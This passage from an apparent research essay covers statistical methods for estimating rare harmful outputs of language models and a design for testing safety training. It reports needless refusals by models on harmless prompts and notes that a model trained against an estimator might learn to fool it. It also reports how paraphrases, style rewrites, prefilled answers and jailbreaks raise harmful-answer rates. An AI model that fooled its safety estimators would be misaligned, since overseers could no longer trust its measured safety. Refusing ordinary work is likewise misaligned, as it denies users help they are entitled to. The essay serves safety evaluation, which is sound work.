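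Path extrapolation can miss harmful answers for the same reason. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 samples for a reason unrelated to refusal, and blending leaves that rate unchanged. At points on the path where 1% to 50% of answers are harmful, this extra 0.1% is too small to notice. The fitted line could then predict a risk of one in a million for a model whose true risk is 1,000 times higher.

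On requests where plain sampling finds harmful answers from the original model, testers can look for gaps by collecting those answers and computing how likely the variant is to write each one. A weight above 1 means the variant writes that answer less often than the original does. Using several variants made in different ways would also help, because they are less likely to share the same gap. Drawing half the answers from the original model caps the weights at 2. This prevents the huge overestimates, but answers too rare for plain sampling remain as hard to find as before.

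The 3/n bound holds whatever the harmful answers look like. If the judge flags none of 10,000 answers sampled from the original model, a tester can be 95% confident that it would flag no more than about 0.03% of the model's answers to that prompt. Any lower figure obtained by sampling from a less safe variant also depends on how well the variant covers the original model's harmful answers.

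## What a test must cover to show distribution-wide change

Even an exact risk for one prompt is a poor guide to how the model responds when the same request is reworded. The 25 paraphrases that Angell and colleagues collected for each StrongREJECT request differed greatly in risk. The table compares the original wording of two requests with the riskiest paraphrase for each model.

| Request | Model | Original wording | Riskiest paraphrase |
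|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 1 in a million | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 8 million | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 1 in 200 billion | 0.15% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7 million | 0.14% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | Estimate of zero | 14% |

Phi-4's risk rose to 19% when it was asked how to spread xenophobic "beliefs" most "potently". If people used the original wording and its 25 paraphrases equally often, Phi-4's average risk on this request would be at least 0.19/26, or 0.7%. That is nearly 8,000 times the risk on the original wording alone.

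Ordinary sampling can check the large estimates but not the smallest ones, so the exact size of the jumps is uncertain. Angell and colleagues drew 200 ordinary answers to each of the riskiest paraphrases, and the results agreed with the estimates, so the high risks are real, at least by the judge's standard. Some paraphrases also changed the request a little. One about starving a dog left out the question of how to make the dog appear to eat normally, which may have made it sound less malicious.

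Changes of style are a harder test than plain paraphrases. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) rewrites harmful tasks in humanities styles while keeping their purpose, extending earlier work on requests written as poems and tales.

### Forecasting the risk of untested prompts

Nobody can test every wording, but the risks of tested prompts can help predict how risky the worst untested ones will be. Engineers use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to the risks of prompts.

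They convert each prompt's risk $R$ into a score $\psi$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts with a higher score. The theory allows three basic shapes for the extreme end of a distribution, and the researchers assume the one called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of $S$ falls in a straight line:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log R),\qquad \log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Setting $S=1/n$ gives the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The logarithm of the top risk then shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk above $10^{-4}$ and one in 1,000 above $10^{-3}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, so the next exponents are 2.25, 1.69 and 1.27.

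| Number of prompts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top risk | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.56% | 2.1% | 5.4% |

The main experiments used prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the highest risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

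Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but the probability is much smaller than the query risk, because the model could give the same information in many other wordings. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring query risk. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword. Forecasts of the highest risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and in three-quarters of cases they correctly predicted whether any prompt would have a risk above 50%. But a keyword search is crude and can't establish that the instructions would work.

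Angell and colleagues made forecasts without fitting a curve. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of tested prompts with a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

If 1% of prompts exceed the threshold, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The researchers pooled 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, which gave 7,725 prompts. They used a random 30% of these to forecast the risks of the other 70%, and the forecasts were close.

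But a random split puts paraphrases of the same request on both sides. The chance that all 25 paraphrases of a request end up in the 70% is $0.7^{25}$, or about one in 7,500. Nearly every "unseen" prompt was a new wording of a request the researchers had already tested. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests but not for new requests. A split that kept all the paraphrases of a request together would test forecasts for new requests.

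A forecast made without fitting a curve to the test results also can't predict a risk above the highest one in the test. If none of about 2,300 tested prompts exceeds a threshold, the formula gives a zero chance that any new prompt will, no matter how many there are. But even if the tested prompts were drawn independently, up to 0.13% of all prompts could exceed the threshold. At that rate, 5,000 new prompts would almost certainly include at least one that does.

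Jones and colleagues' curve avoids that problem but depends on just ten prompts, which may not represent the true extremes. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including one, while a million prompts would include about 20. A curve fitted to the risks of ordinary prompts can't predict the effect of these rare ones. The experiments also extended the curve by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would take six.

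Both methods assume that the new prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. People who change their wording until the model complies are not drawing prompts at random, so the forecasts don't apply to them. Jones and colleagues suggest refitting the curve to actual traffic as it comes in, but a developer who did this would still see a new kind of attack only after someone had used it.

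### Estimating failures without finding them

Some prompts that cause failures may be too hard for any search to find. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate the probability of such failures anyway. Using three very small models, they asked how often a random prompt makes a particular token the model's top choice, a question Parulekar and Liu also studied later. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

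They compared importance sampling over prompts, which has to find some prompts that produce the token, with what they call activation extrapolation. This second method fits a probability distribution to the model's activations on ordinary prompts, then calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. The better of their two versions splits the activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so it can combine the first part from any prompt with the second part from any other. This turns 65,000 real samples into more than four billion artificial ones.

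Suppose a failure requires two unusual conditions inside the network, and each occurs in one prompt in 1,000. In 10,000 prompts, each condition occurs about ten times, but the two almost never occur together. Multiplying their rates gives an estimate of one in a million for the failure, but if one condition makes the other ten times as likely, the true probability is one in 100,000. Parts of the network that are uncorrelated overall can still reach extreme values together more often than they would if they were independent.

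Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation in the experiments, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it would work even where searching for inputs that produce the output is hopeless. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but that output's probability is easy to estimate because the function's outputs behave like random numbers.

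Wu and Hilton also propose training a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that cause failures and train on them. With activation extrapolation, the model could get a training signal before anyone had found a failure, which training on sampled answers can't provide. They did not run this training. The model might learn to make the estimate wrong instead of making the failure rarer, for example by linking the two parts that the method treats as independent, so a developer would need to check the result with a different estimator.

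These experiments are much simpler than real deployment. Wu and Hilton draw each prompt token independently, and the model outputs a single token without sampling. A harmful answer can be hundreds of sampled tokens long, and only a judge can identify it. Wu and Hilton suggest that the event could include a second model's verdict, but an estimator would then have to model both networks' activations across the whole answer.

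Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. Their paper, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, identifies modeling the activations layer by layer as a way to get better estimates, but reports results only for the three small models. In 2026, Parulekar and Liu were still using models of that size, with at most four layers.

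### What outsiders can verify on closed models

Someone who tests a closed model sends prompts to a service, which may include filters as well as the model. If the filters block a share $c$ of the harmful answers, then

$$R_{\text{service}}=(1-c)\,R_{\text{model}}.$$

A model with a query risk of 10% behind a filter that catches 99% of harmful answers looks the same from outside as an unfiltered model with a risk of 0.1%. If someone stole the parameters or found a way around the filter, the first model's risk would be 100 times the second's. A filter that screens prompts hides even more, because it can block all 10,000 attempts at a request, so the tester gets no samples from the model.

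A refusal rate therefore describes the service through which a model is tested. *RefusalBench* gave 19 leading models identical prompts about biological research in May 2026, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through others, although the uncertainty was large. The same safety-policy code accompanied 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals, and the paper attributes the higher odds to how the models were accessed rather than to their parameters.

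*Toward a safer future* (2026), by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a Safety Index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The company ran closed models through their developers' services and open models on its own machines without safety filters. This is a reasonable way to compare what a motivated attacker would face. But a closed model's score may depend heavily on its filters, while an open model's score reflects only the model, so a gap between them isn't evidence about safety training.

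The launch article discusses refusals by the service separately from refusals by the model. This separation helps outsiders estimate how often the model alone would refuse, but only to within a range. Suppose the model refuses 60% of harmful requests, a filter blocks 30% and the remaining 10% get an answer. Without the filter, the model might have refused anywhere from 60% to 90%, because nobody outside the company knows how it would have responded to the blocked requests.

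Other public tests report success rates for only one attempt. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, jailbreaks for chemical weapons succeeded in one attempt 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. With 100 attempts per attack, the rate could range from 5.7%, if the same attacks always work and the rest never do, to 99.7%, if every attack has a 5.7% chance on each attempt.

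A provider that rejects prefilled answers blocks that attack without making the model itself safer. Without prefilling, testers who want to measure the risk after a compliant start have to keep sampling until the model writes one itself. Collecting 100 such starts from the hypothetical Model A would take about 100,000 samples.

The UK AI Security Institute had access to an early snapshot of a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). An early snapshot would allow a before-and-after comparison only if it was taken before the safety training. The public also has to trust the results, but Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *HELM Safety* that the wider community couldn't corroborate the tests that outside evaluators had run before release.

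### A test design

A test of whether safety training changed the whole distribution needs several parts, because each supports a different claim.

| Part of the test | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The same prompts for the model before and after safety training | Safety training caused the change |
| Several temperatures, with no cutoff for unlikely tokens | The change extends beyond the likeliest answers |
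| Prefixes of the lengths used in training | The model recovers from starts like those it practiced on |
| Longer prefixes, from other writers and inside refusals | Recovery is a general skill |
| New wordings of known requests | The change doesn't depend on particular phrases |
| Entirely new requests | The change carries over to other harms |
| Confidence bounds for every condition | The remaining risk is below a stated level |
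| People checking the judge's decisions | The counts reflect real harm |
| Harmless prompts and harmless prefixes | The model isn't safe merely because it refuses everything |

The best baseline is a copy of the base model with the same chat training but no refusals. The useful measure for each condition is the factor by which safety training divides the odds of a harmful answer. Suppose the copy has a 60% risk of harm both with and without a 25-token prefix, while the safety-trained model has a risk of 0.1% without the prefix and 3% with it. Safety training has then divided the odds by about 1,500 without the prefix and about 48 with it, so it still has an effect 25 tokens into the answer, but a much smaller one. Sampling both models at the same temperature also corrects for incoherent text, which makes both look less harmful at high temperatures.

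If the recovery examples in training began with harmful prefixes of up to 100 tokens, the test should also include prefixes of 250 and 500 tokens. The judge should first score each prefix alone, so that testers can discard those past the harm horizon.

Testers must decide how to divide their samples among prompts. If a model gives 100 harmless answers to each of 300 prompts, those 30,000 answers do not prove that the average risk on new prompts is below one in 10,000. If 1% of all prompts always led to harm, a random set of 300 would contain none of them in about 5% of tests. One harmless answer to each of 30,000 independently drawn prompts would support the bound on the average, but the test could miss a prompt that leads to harm once in 100 attempts. A good test needs a broad set of prompts with few answers each and a smaller set with many answers each. On the smaller set, estimators that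 sample from a less safe variant of the model can extend the test to rarer failures.

The bounds must also account for the number of conditions. With 20 conditions and a separate 95% bound for each, up to one bound would be wrong on average. Raising the confidence for each bound to 99.75% keeps the chance of any error below 5%. The bound after $n$ harmless answers then rises from about $3/n$ to about $6/n$, so the test needs about twice as many samples to reach the same bound.

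People should read answers that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. If they read 300 passed answers and find none harmful, 1% of passed answers could still be harmful. So even if the judge flags none of 30,000 answers, the true risk could still be 1%. Reading all 30,000 would solve the problem, but it takes less work to test the judge on answers that people have already found harmful. If the judge catches at least 90% of them, dividing the upper bound on the risk by 0.9 corrects for the misses, provided that these answers resemble the ones the tested model would write.

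Testers can start with XSTest's harmless prompts to check for needless refusals, but these may no longer separate current models well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, which covers results for 81 models, lists the benchmark as saturated. Harder prompts still show large differences. On the *RefusalBench* leaderboard, nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous biology prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless ones ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Testers should also prefill the beginnings of harmless answers, because a model trained to recover from harmful beginnings could learn to break off a chemistry lesson halfway through.
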